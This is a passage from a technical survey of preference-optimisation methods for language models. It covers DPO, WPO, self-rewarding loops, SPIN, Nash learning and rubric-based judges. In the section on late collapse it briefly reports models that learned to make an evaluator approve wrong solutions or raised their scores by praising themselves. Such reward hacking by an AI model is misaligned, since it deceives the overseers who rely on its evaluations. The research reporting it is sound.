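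Theory is little help in choosing $\eta$. For 60,000 pairs and a very simple reward class, Liu and colleagues' formula gives an $\eta$ of about 0.0014 if rewards range from 0 to 1, but less than a millionth if they range from 0 to 5. They chose 0.005 by comparing trained models on held-out prompts. A developer who does the same needs a reliable way to judge the policy's new responses.

New labels reduce the need for caution. In the length example, the worst-case policy stops at 150 words because no labels cover longer responses. If people then compare 150-word responses with 170-word ones and prefer the longer ones, a reward that peaks at 150 words is no longer plausible, and the policy can safely go further. Without new labels, the policy stays at 150 words however long it trains.

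## Does training directly on preference pairs avoid the gap?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't avoid the gap, although it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Its loss is computed only on the responses that people compared, so it doesn't directly constrain anything else the policy might write.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ about half the time each and $y_3$ once in a million, so the preference data only compares $y_1$ with $y_2$. Two very different policies can then have exactly the same DPO loss:

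| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60% | 40% | almost 0 | 0.02 nats |
| Second policy | 6% | 4% | 90% | 12.1 nats |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$, which is 1.5 for both policies. The second policy usually writes $y_3$, which nobody has judged. DPO allows this because $Z(x)$ cancels in its derivation, so the loss constrains the ratio between the two labelled responses but not their total probability. PPO estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples, so if $\beta$ is 0.1, it would penalise the second policy by about 1.4 points each time it wrote $y_3$.

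Learning the labelled rewards accurately doesn't solve the problem, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose the rewards are shifted so that $Z(x) = 1$, and the reward implied by the DPO policy is too low by a small amount $\delta$ for both labelled responses. Then

$$\pi(y_1) + \pi(y_2) = e^{-\delta/\beta}$$

and the rest of the probability goes to $y_3$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of only 0.05 points gives $y_3$ 39%. With $\beta = 0.01$, it gives $y_3$ more than 99%. The proof shows that DPO's loss permits such a policy, not that training will produce it. But several groups have observed DPO lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, and that probability has to go to other responses.

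### When unlabelled responses gain probability

This movement can be useful. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, and labelled pairs drawn from only 50 of those responses. The best response was among the other 50. DPO lowered the average probability of the preferred responses but raised the probability of the best one, because the shared features allowed it to generalise from the labels. When they repeated the experiment with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO still raised the average probability of unlabelled responses, but the labels gave no information about which of them were good.

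In the length example, a DPO policy whose implied reward rises steadily with length would overshoot the best length, as would a policy trained against the linear reward model. DPO therefore relies on the policy itself to generalise in the same way a reward model would otherwise have to.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues compare DPO with methods that sample from the policy by asking how well the reference model's responses cover other policies. Both coefficients below are the largest value of a probability ratio:

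$$C_{\text{global}} = \max_{\text{all }\pi}\;\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad C_{\text{local}} = \max_{\pi:\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\leq 2R/\beta}\;\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $R$ is the largest absolute reward that the reward model can give. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error on the reference model's responses, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most order $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and reinforcement learning with a reward model falls short by at most order $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, because it leaves out policies that the KL penalty would rule out.

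Global coverage is an extreme requirement for a language model because it applies even to a policy that always writes the reference model's least likely response. If that response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least $10^{400}$.

The local coefficient can also be very large. A policy within 1 nat of the reference model can still give 10% of its probability to a response that is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The result also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, since an unbounded score for $y_3$ would ruin reinforcement learning too. This assumption is reasonable because developers usually clip or normalise rewards. The theory gives good reason to think that sampling from the policy limits how far it can drift, but sampling doesn't make the reward model accurate on the responses the policy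 ends up producing.

### Adding a limit to DPO

As a remedy, the same team proposed Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels or reward model. An SFT loss on the preferred responses also restrains DPO, but by making those responses more probable.

On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger. These are averages over three runs. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO had a length-corrected score of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.4% for DPO. HyPO still trailed published PPO results on summaries, which Song and colleagues take as a sign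 that coverage doesn't explain all of PPO's advantage.

Another remedy gives each response its own target probability. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $Z(x)$ has a known value, $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, and no longer has to cancel. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises a response's probability only if it beats about 77% of the reference model's responses. Training can therefore make two poor responses less likely without counting the better one as a success. But the method needs a reward model to score the responses, so its targets can be wrong where the reward model is wrong.

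### GANPO: a limit on internal representations

KL divergence measures changes in token probabilities, which can be a poor guide to changes in meaning. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share almost no tokens, while "Hi there" and "Hit there" are nearly identical. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, therefore compare the final-layer hidden states that the policy and the reference model compute for the same labelled responses. Their method, GANPO, minimises

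$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,D(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $p_\theta$ and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the distributions of those hidden states. Nobody can compute the divergence $D$ directly, so GANPO estimates it with discriminators, as a generative adversarial network does. One discriminator compares the two models' hidden states for preferred responses, and another does so for rejected ones. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* pulls the policy towards exemplars, whereas GANPO holds it near its starting point.

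Length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all four comparisons:

| Model | DPO | DPO with GANPO | SimPO | SimPO with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.8% | 29.7% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.3% | 33.9% | 48.3% | 50.5% |

The gains of 0.7 to 2.2 points are small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. They also depended on the discriminator's design. With a simpler discriminator, GANPO scored 27.5% on the Gemma model, slightly below plain DPO.

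Jiang and colleagues tested robustness by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. GANPO's lead over DPO widened at temperatures of 1.0 and above. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow exact instructions, DPO's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.0, and GANPO's fell less.

At a temperature of 1.5, the scores from GANPO's discriminator had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a larger gold reward model, against 0.14 for an ordinary reward model. At 2.0, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.50.

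These results show robustness to random noise, which differs from the shift that training causes. At a temperature of 2.0, much of the text is probably garbled, and a discriminator can do well by recognising that. A policy trained for a high score usually writes fluent text with subtler faults, such as padding. GANPO also never samples from the policy during training, so its discriminators can't detect that the policy has begun to write $y_3$. It affects unlabelled responses only indirectly, through the representations they share with labelled ones.

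### Weighting the pairs by the policy's probability

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) weights each preference pair by how likely the current policy is to produce both responses. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derive this weighting in *WPO* by supposing that endless pairs of responses are sampled from the current policy, and that DPO is trained only on those found in the preference data. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so WPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by that product. It needs no new samples or labels, and no record of which model wrote the pairs.

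Ackermann and colleagues object that this is not a true importance weight, because it leaves out the division by the source model's probabilities. That is correct only if the source model chose uniformly among all possible responses, which no language model does. In the A and B example, treating each kind as a single response, the difference is large:

| Kind of pair | Share of the labelled data | Share after WPO weighting | Share after exact weighting |
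|---|---|---|---|
| Two A responses | 81% | 48% | 4% |
| One A, one B | 18% | 43% | 32% |
| Two B responses | 1% | 9% | 64% |

WPO shifts the data in the right direction but doesn't remove the old model's bias toward A. Ackermann and colleagues accept that assuming a uniform source may be reasonable when the source is unknown, as it is for many public datasets.

The version used in practice is further from exact weighting, because the probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously. WPO instead takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, after adjusting each for how uncertain the policy is at that point. Suppose 100 next tokens are equally likely. Each has a probability of 1%, although any of them would be typical of the policy. WPO divides a token's probability by the expected probability of a sampled token, here also 1%, so the token gets a weight of 1. This adjustment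 raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 22.0% to 24.4%.

On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many other models, training with WPO instead of DPO raised the average AlpacaEval 2 score over five runs from 20.6% to 24.4% for the Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gain is roughly three times the variation between runs for Mistral and several times the variation for Llama.

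Independent results for WPO are weaker. Ackermann and colleagues report mixed figures, although they describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO. Compared with DPO, WPO changed the win rate by between −0.3 and +3.3 points on four summarisation tests and lowered it by 1.5 and 3.1 points on two chatbot tests. Their preference pairs came from the policy's own SFT model, so there was less of a gap for WPO to correct.

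A further experiment suggests that the rejected response is the one that needs to be close to the policy. When Zhou and colleagues used only the rejected response's probability as the weight, they got results about as good as with full WPO. Using only the preferred response's probability usually did worse than plain DPO. This makes sense because a policy learns little from being trained to avoid something it would never write, but it can learn something new from another model's good response.

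The weight on rejected responses may also help for a simpler reason. As training makes a rejected response less probable, its weight shrinks, so the loss stops pushing it down and less probability moves to unlabelled responses. Measuring how much probability each method moves to responses outside the data would test this explanation.

### When a policy's own responses are worse training data

If distance from the policy were the main problem, pairs of the policy's own responses should always work best. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training each of five models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's existing responses or on the model's own responses to the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model standing in for human judges, labelled both sets. The table shows the change in length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score, in points. Both second-round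 columns start from the model trained on existing responses in round one.

| Model | Score at start | Round 1, existing | Round 1, own | Round 2, existing | Round 2, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4% | +1.8 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
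| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8% | −0.5 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

Only Llama 3, the strongest model, gained more from its own responses in both rounds. The three weakest models always did better with existing responses. Zephyr did better with existing responses in the first round, which made it a much better model, and then with its own in the second.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs diverse responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality responses to refine its behaviour. To find out which stage a model is in, they have the judge compare its responses with the existing ones. They recommend training on the model's own responses if those win more than half of the comparisons. At the start, Llama 3's responses won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Across the five models, each tested from three starting points, this rule picked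 the better dataset 14 times out of 15.

The rule measures quality rather than distance, so its success suggests that much of the benefit of on-policy data comes from better responses. The rule is less reliable with SLiC-HF, another method of training on pairs. In one case it favoured Llama 3's own responses, and training on them cut the model's score from 28.9% to 12.7%.

Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test by training Zephyr on a third set of pairs, written by Llama 3. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied, and they were off-policy for Zephyr because a different model wrote them.

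| Source of the responses | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (many models) | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

In the first round, Zephyr's own responses were no more useful than Llama 3's, and UltraFeedback's were more than twice as useful as either. Sun and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's advantage to its diversity. Because its responses come from many models, they may also differ more in quality, which would make the preferred response more clearly better. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

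### Six ways to choose the pairs

The experiments by Matrenok and colleagues point the same way. They treated the source of the training data as something to tune, like the learning rate, and tried six settings for each method. The policy either did or did not first go through supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses. It then trained on one of three kinds of pair:

- the dataset's existing responses
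- the best and worst of six responses from the policy as it stood before preference training
- two of those six responses chosen at random

The reward model ArmoRM ranked every pair. The team trained versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B with four methods, including DPO, on two datasets.

Most methods did best with the existing responses in Magpie-Air, which came from a stronger model than either policy. With UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the policies' own, most did best with the policies' responses instead. Similarly, fine-tuning Llama on the preferred responses raised its score from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air but lowered it to 9.8% with UltraFeedback. The responses in both datasets came from other models, so being off-policy cannot by itself explain the difference.

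When Matrenok and colleagues tested their own method on Magpie-Air, the policy's own responses worked better with a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), and the existing responses worked better with a weak one ($\beta = 0.003$). A strong penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, so it benefits most from learning to choose among its usual responses. With a weak penalty, it can move towards the stronger model's responses. They warn that such weak penalties, though common in research papers, may be unstable in large training projects.

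DPO also did better in multiple cases with random pairs than with the best and worst of six responses, which is surprising because the best and worst differ more clearly. One possible reason is that choosing the highest score out of six also selects for the reward model's mistakes. It also creates a distribution shift, since the best of six responses can follow a distribution almost 1 nat from the policy's. Random pairs are a fair sample of what the policy writes and include more of the close comparisons that the policy still has to learn.

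### Distance or quality?

Zephyr's second round gives the clearest estimate of how much distance from the policy matters. Training on Zephyr's own responses raised the length-corrected win rate by 9.5 points more than training on UltraFeedback's. Training on Llama 3's responses, which were also off-policy, raised it by 5.6 points more than training on UltraFeedback's, so better responses account for nearly 60% of the advantage. Closeness to the policy could explain the remaining 4 or so points, but this is uncertain because, without the length correction, training on Llama 3's responses and on Zephyr's own gave almost the same win rate (37.0% and 36.9%).

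WPO provides a separate estimate, since it changes the weights but not the responses. Its gains of 3.8 and 5.6 points on UltraFeedback are about the same size, although mixed results elsewhere make them less convincing. Closeness to the policy therefore seems to add a few points on this benchmark when the existing data comes from other models. The choice of responses can matter more, as in Zephyr's first round, where diverse responses from other models beat its own by 7 points.

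These figures come from short training runs, and closeness probably matters more in long ones. A policy that has moved far from its data needs evidence about its new mistakes, which better responses from another model may not provide. The WPO results suggest that a reasonable compromise is to take preferred responses from the best available source and rejected ones from the current policy. Zhou and colleagues got their best results by mixing the two sources, which gave 42.0% for Mistral, compared with 24.4% on UltraFeedback alone. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the new responses and labelled all of them, so much of that gain may come from new annotation.

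Before replacing a dataset, a developer could have people compare some of the policy's responses with existing responses to the same prompts. About 400 comparisons would be enough to distinguish Zephyr's 40% or Llama 3's 62% from an even split.

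## Can a model generate and judge its own training pairs?

A language model can generate its own training pairs by writing several responses to each prompt, which a judge then ranks. The developer trains the model on the resulting pairs, usually with DPO, and the updated model writes the next set of responses. Repeating this keeps the training data close to the model's current outputs, but it helps only if the judge ranks those outputs correctly.

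In iterative DPO, the judge is a fixed reward model. Its scores don't count as new annotation, but nothing corrects its mistakes on new responses. A stronger AI model can judge instead, but its judgments do count as new annotation. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that the experiments in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) used GPT-4 this way and also added GPT-4's own responses to the training data. The policy can also judge its own responses, which involves no new annotation.

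### A model that grades itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had Llama 2 70B act as both policy and judge. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading a response. An earlier version of the model wrote the grades, and the team kept only those that agreed with existing human rankings. Each round then had five steps:

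1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each response out of 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The score is the average of three attempts.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the result starts the next round.

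| | Before the first round | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did response length, and the win rates aren't corrected for length. The model also became a slightly better judge without any new grading examples. However, the test used human-written responses, so it doesn't show how well the model judged its own, much longer ones. The loop also had outside help from Claude 2, which compared saved versions of the policy to decide when to stop each training run.

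*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method as a baseline with Llama 3 8B and added a control on response length. Responses stayed at about 2,000 characters, but the length-corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 34.9% in three rounds, so longer responses can't explain all of the improvement. A fourth round added only 0.6 points.

Self-grading works less well for small models and for mathematics. *IPO* (2025) reports that a model grading on a five-point scale often gives the good and bad responses the same score, especially when the model is small. Yuan and colleagues saw little improvement in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) proposes judging each step of a solution separately.

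### SPIN: learning to beat an earlier version

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs no judge because it always treats a response from an existing dataset as better than the policy's own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already gone through SFT. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt in the SFT dataset, which also contains a target response $y$. The next policy minimises

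$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's response as the winner and the current policy $\pi_t$ as the reference model. The term $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ works like a discriminator's score, which training raises for the dataset's responses and lowers for those from $\pi_t$. Because the score depends on the probabilities the new policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns, learning to tell the two sources apart also makes the new policy write more like the dataset.

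The best possible score is $\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$ plus a constant, the same result that Ma and colleagues proved for adversarial training. Setting the two expressions equal gives the next policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose long B responses make up 80% of the policy's outputs and 50% of the dataset. With $\beta = 2$, their share of the outputs falls to 67%, then 59%, then 54%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share overshoots to 20% and then returns to 80%. Chen and colleagues recommend raising $\beta$ as the policy approaches the data.

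Once the distributions match, the labels contain no information. Both responses come from the same distribution, so the average difference between their scores is zero for any new policy. Because the loss is convex, differences that vary around zero give a higher average loss than a constant difference of zero. The old policy produces that constant zero, so it already has the lowest possible loss, $\log 2$. Training therefore cannot improve the policy beyond the quality of the dataset, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. As in the adversarial game, any advantage over SFT must come from training on the policy's own mistakes.

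The SPIN experiments used 50,000 prompts to train a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already been through SFT on the same data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 60.8 after one round, 62.1 after two and 63.2 after four. Further SFT added less than one point. The paper describes the target responses as human, but they come from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated. SPIN therefore had a stronger model's responses to imitate, as *Adversarial Preference Optimization* did.

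SPIN did much worse in a later comparison, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used it as a baseline. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 8.7% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 after SFT. Over four rounds, SPIN scored between 5.0% and 8.9%, while self-rewarding reached 19.9%. The team may have tuned SPIN less than their own method, but a low limit on how much SPIN can improve a model would also explain the result.

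### Preferences that no score can represent

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. Three groups of people judge three answers, and each group cares about only one comparison:

| Share of people | Their one firm preference |
|---|---|
| 30% | $y_2$ over $y_1$ |
| 35% | $y_1$ over $y_3$ |
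| 35% | $y_3$ over $y_2$ |

Everyone chooses at random in the other comparisons. Overall, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 65% of the time, $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats $y_2$. No set of scores can represent this cycle. A reward model gives $y_1$ a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that only maximises reward always writes $y_1$. A small change in the sizes of the groups could make the policy switch completely to another answer.

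Nash learning replaces the score with a preference model, $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y'\mid x)$, which reads both responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. The goal is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the example, it writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ 35% of the time each and $y_3$ 30% of the time.

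Cycles also make scores go out of date as the policy changes. The best-fitting score for $y_1$ is high if the data mostly compares it with $y_3$ and low if the data mostly compares it with $y_2$, so it depends on what the policy was writing when people labelled the pairs. The correct prediction for a given pair doesn't change. Munos and colleagues conclude that a preference model essentially doesn't depend on the distribution of its training data. This is true with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but with limited data a preference model can fail in the same way as a reward model. For example, a preference model trained only on responses of 50 to 150 words may learn to always prefer the longer response.

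The method that Wu and colleagues propose, SPPO, approaches the equilibrium through repeated rounds. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a preference model compares them all, and each response gets a win rate $\hat w(y)$ against the group. Training then aims for

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = \eta\left(\hat w(y) - \tfrac12\right)$$

With $\eta = 1$, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons should become about 35% more probable, and one that wins half should keep the same probability. Unlike DPO, SPPO gives each response its own target. In theory, the average of the policies from $T$ rounds approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, though the individual policies may keep cycling.

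The SPPO experiments used PairRM, a fixed preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as the judge. SPPO reached length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores of 28.5% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 38.8% with Llama 3 8B, gains of more than 11 points. SPPO still inherits the judge's errors. *S-SPPO* (2026) found that training becomes unstable when the judge is nearly certain that one of two responses with the same meaning is better, and proposed adjusting for their similarity.

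### When good and bad responses become alike

As a policy improves, its worst response to a prompt may become almost as good as its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this in self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for the chosen and rejected responses shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The update from DPO is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

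If the two responses have nearly the same internal representation, these gradients almost cancel and the policy learns very little.

Their remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, changes both responses in the pair. The rejected response comes from the initial model whenever that model's worst response scores lower than the current policy's. To improve the chosen response, they train a temporary policy on these pairs and use its best response if it scores higher than the current policy's best. This doubles the training in each round, so they run two rounds instead of four.

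| Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | Length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 8.7% |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.9% |
| Rejected responses from the initial model | 4 | 25.7% |
| Both changes | 2 | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the rejected responses. The gain over self-rewarding was 12.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 3.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, and almost nothing for a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Using an outside judge of 13 billion parameters instead of the policy improved both methods, while a 6-billion-parameter judge made little difference. Self-judging therefore removes the need for a separate judge, but it has no clear advantage over a good one.

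Using old responses as the rejected side also has a drawback. Zhou and colleagues found that resembling the current policy's output matters more for the rejected response than for the chosen one. The drawback may not have mattered over a few rounds, when the initial model's mistakes were still relevant.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) changes the reference model instead. In its experiments, ordinary iterative DPO peaked at a length-corrected win rate of 28.7% in the second round and fell to 23.4% in the third. The third-round win rate was 31.6% with an average of earlier policies as the reference, and 38.8% with learned weights for each policy.

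### How small biases build up

A model that rewards itself may become more confident without getting better. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a simplified version in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the current policy. By the formula for the best policy, each round gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If a policy writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1, three rounds raise A's share to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds, but they define a poor model as one that gives little probability to its own most likely response. The theorem is about confidence and consistency, so this example would be a success by its standard even if people preferred B.

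In practice, a self-rewarding model judges responses by writing out grades. It can give low grades to responses it is likely to generate, but it may still favour its own style. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites evidence that leading models recognise and prefer their own outputs, and that fine-tuning can strengthen both tendencies. When all the candidates come from the same policy, this bias gives none of them an obvious advantage, though it could still favour the most typical one. The bias matters more when the judge compares responses from different versions of the model, as in Temporal Self-Rewarding. *Breaking the Mirror* tries to reduce it by adjusting the judge's internal activations, while *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries changing the style of the responses and the judge's training data.

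In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens a trait. They gave models traits such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional tone, then trained each generation on the previous one's outputs. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually stayed the same or faded.

Their DPO experiments used no judge and always labeled the newest model's response as better than the initial model's. When each round continued from the previous policy, the optimistic and mystical traits grew in most runs, sometimes to an extreme, and sentences became much shorter in a representative run. The traits mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the initial model. Wolf and colleagues similarly found that restarting prevents damage from carrying over between rounds.

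These results suggest another risk in taking rejected responses from the initial model. If the judge nearly always prefers the newer response, the pairs reward everything that has changed since the start, including harmless and unwanted habits. Temporal Self-Rewarding's responses averaged 2,063 characters on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 1,882 for ordinary self-rewarding and 1,324 after SFT. *G-Zero* (2026) limits this growth by normalising the DPO loss for length, and keeps pairs with smaller differences so that the policy can't rely on obvious cues.

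Repeated preference training can also make responses less varied, which leaves less to choose from in the next round. To counter this, *DIVE* (2025) samples more responses per question, keeps responses from all earlier rounds and selects for variety as well as quality. The loss isn't inevitable, however. In the DPO runs by Roe and colleagues, the model's next words at first became less predictable as the trait grew stronger, and variety fell only when the text became incoherent.

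### Late collapse and outside checks

A self-judging loop can fail late in training, so a short experiment may miss the failure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. When training continued far past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a cruder exploit, in which a model raised its score by praising itself, and bases part of the reward on a rule-based check.

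Training can also collapse when the judge is reliable. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competitive programming and used a program to check its code. The model's first-attempt success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that the training process alone can cause such a collapse and notes that KL constraints did not prevent it. Besides a reliable judge, a developer therefore needs to save earlier versions of the model and test them on held-out problems.

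### Updating the judge's criteria

Some judges score responses against a rubric, a list of written criteria for a particular prompt. A rubric that separates good from bad responses early in training may stop doing so once the policy meets every criterion. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of responses to the same prompt, so a group with identical scores provides no training signal, a problem researchers call advantage collapse.

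In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in EvoLM, which switches every 50 steps between training a model to answer prompts and training the same model to write rubrics. On 100 fixed prompts, all the scores within a group were identical in 27–32% of groups at each check up to step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000.

Their own method, RACE, decides when to update the rubrics by looking at the scores and the responses. It also uses one model, Qwen3-8B, for both roles, while a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model applies the rubrics. RACE sorts each group of eight responses as follows:

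| Scores | Responses | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | Any | Train the policy on the group |
| Nearly equal | Similar to one another | Skip the group, because the policy has lost variety |
| Nearly equal | Varied | Skip the group and save its highest- and lowest-scoring responses for training the rubric writer |

RACE starts training the rubric writer when too many groups have scores that are both high and nearly equal. Scores count as nearly equal if their standard deviation is low or many pairs tie. RACE switches back to training the policy when the rubrics stop improving. It measures the variety of responses by the share of distinct three-word sequences and by the distance between numerical representations of the responses' meanings.

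Over the whole run, about 24.5% of RACE's groups had identical scores, only slightly below EvoLM's rate before step 800. The main difference is that EvoLM's rate later increased, while RACE's showed no lasting rise. RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 70.1 with fixed rubrics from Qwen3-8B. When RACE sorted the groups but switched roles on a fixed schedule, it also averaged 71.3, so the timing of the updates seems to matter. The tests provide little evidence about open-ended responses, where rubrics are most useful.

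RACE uses no new annotation, which limits what its rubrics can learn. The order of each saved pair comes from the old rubric, which barely separated the two responses. A new rubric gets the full reward if it keeps that order and separates the pair by at least as much as the old rubric did, or by at least 0.05 if the old difference was smaller. If the old rubric ranked the pair wrongly, training reinforces the mistake. Having people label some of the saved pairs would correct this, and RACE has already identified these as pairs its own judge can't reliably rank.

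## What happens to helpfulness and harmlessness?

The same qualities can make a response both more helpful and more harmful. If someone asks for help with a bank robbery, a complete plan is more helpful than a vague one, but it also does more damage. A refusal prevents that damage but doesn't help, and a model that refuses too readily will refuse a novelist writing about a robbery. On most requests, helpfulness and harmlessness don't conflict, because no sensible answer would hurt anyone.

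Distribution shift sharpens the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness where it exists. If the starting model refuses provocative prompts 10% of the time, only about 1% of the labelled pairs compare two refusals. Training for harmlessness then makes refusal the usual response. Because the reward model was trained on so few of these comparisons, it does little to teach the policy that a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative is better than a curt one. Training for helpfulness alone causes the reverse problem. The policy's answers to dangerous requests become more detailed and competent than any that people checked for harm, and a model trained to judge the old answers is least reliable on these new ones.

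### What Anthropic found in 2022

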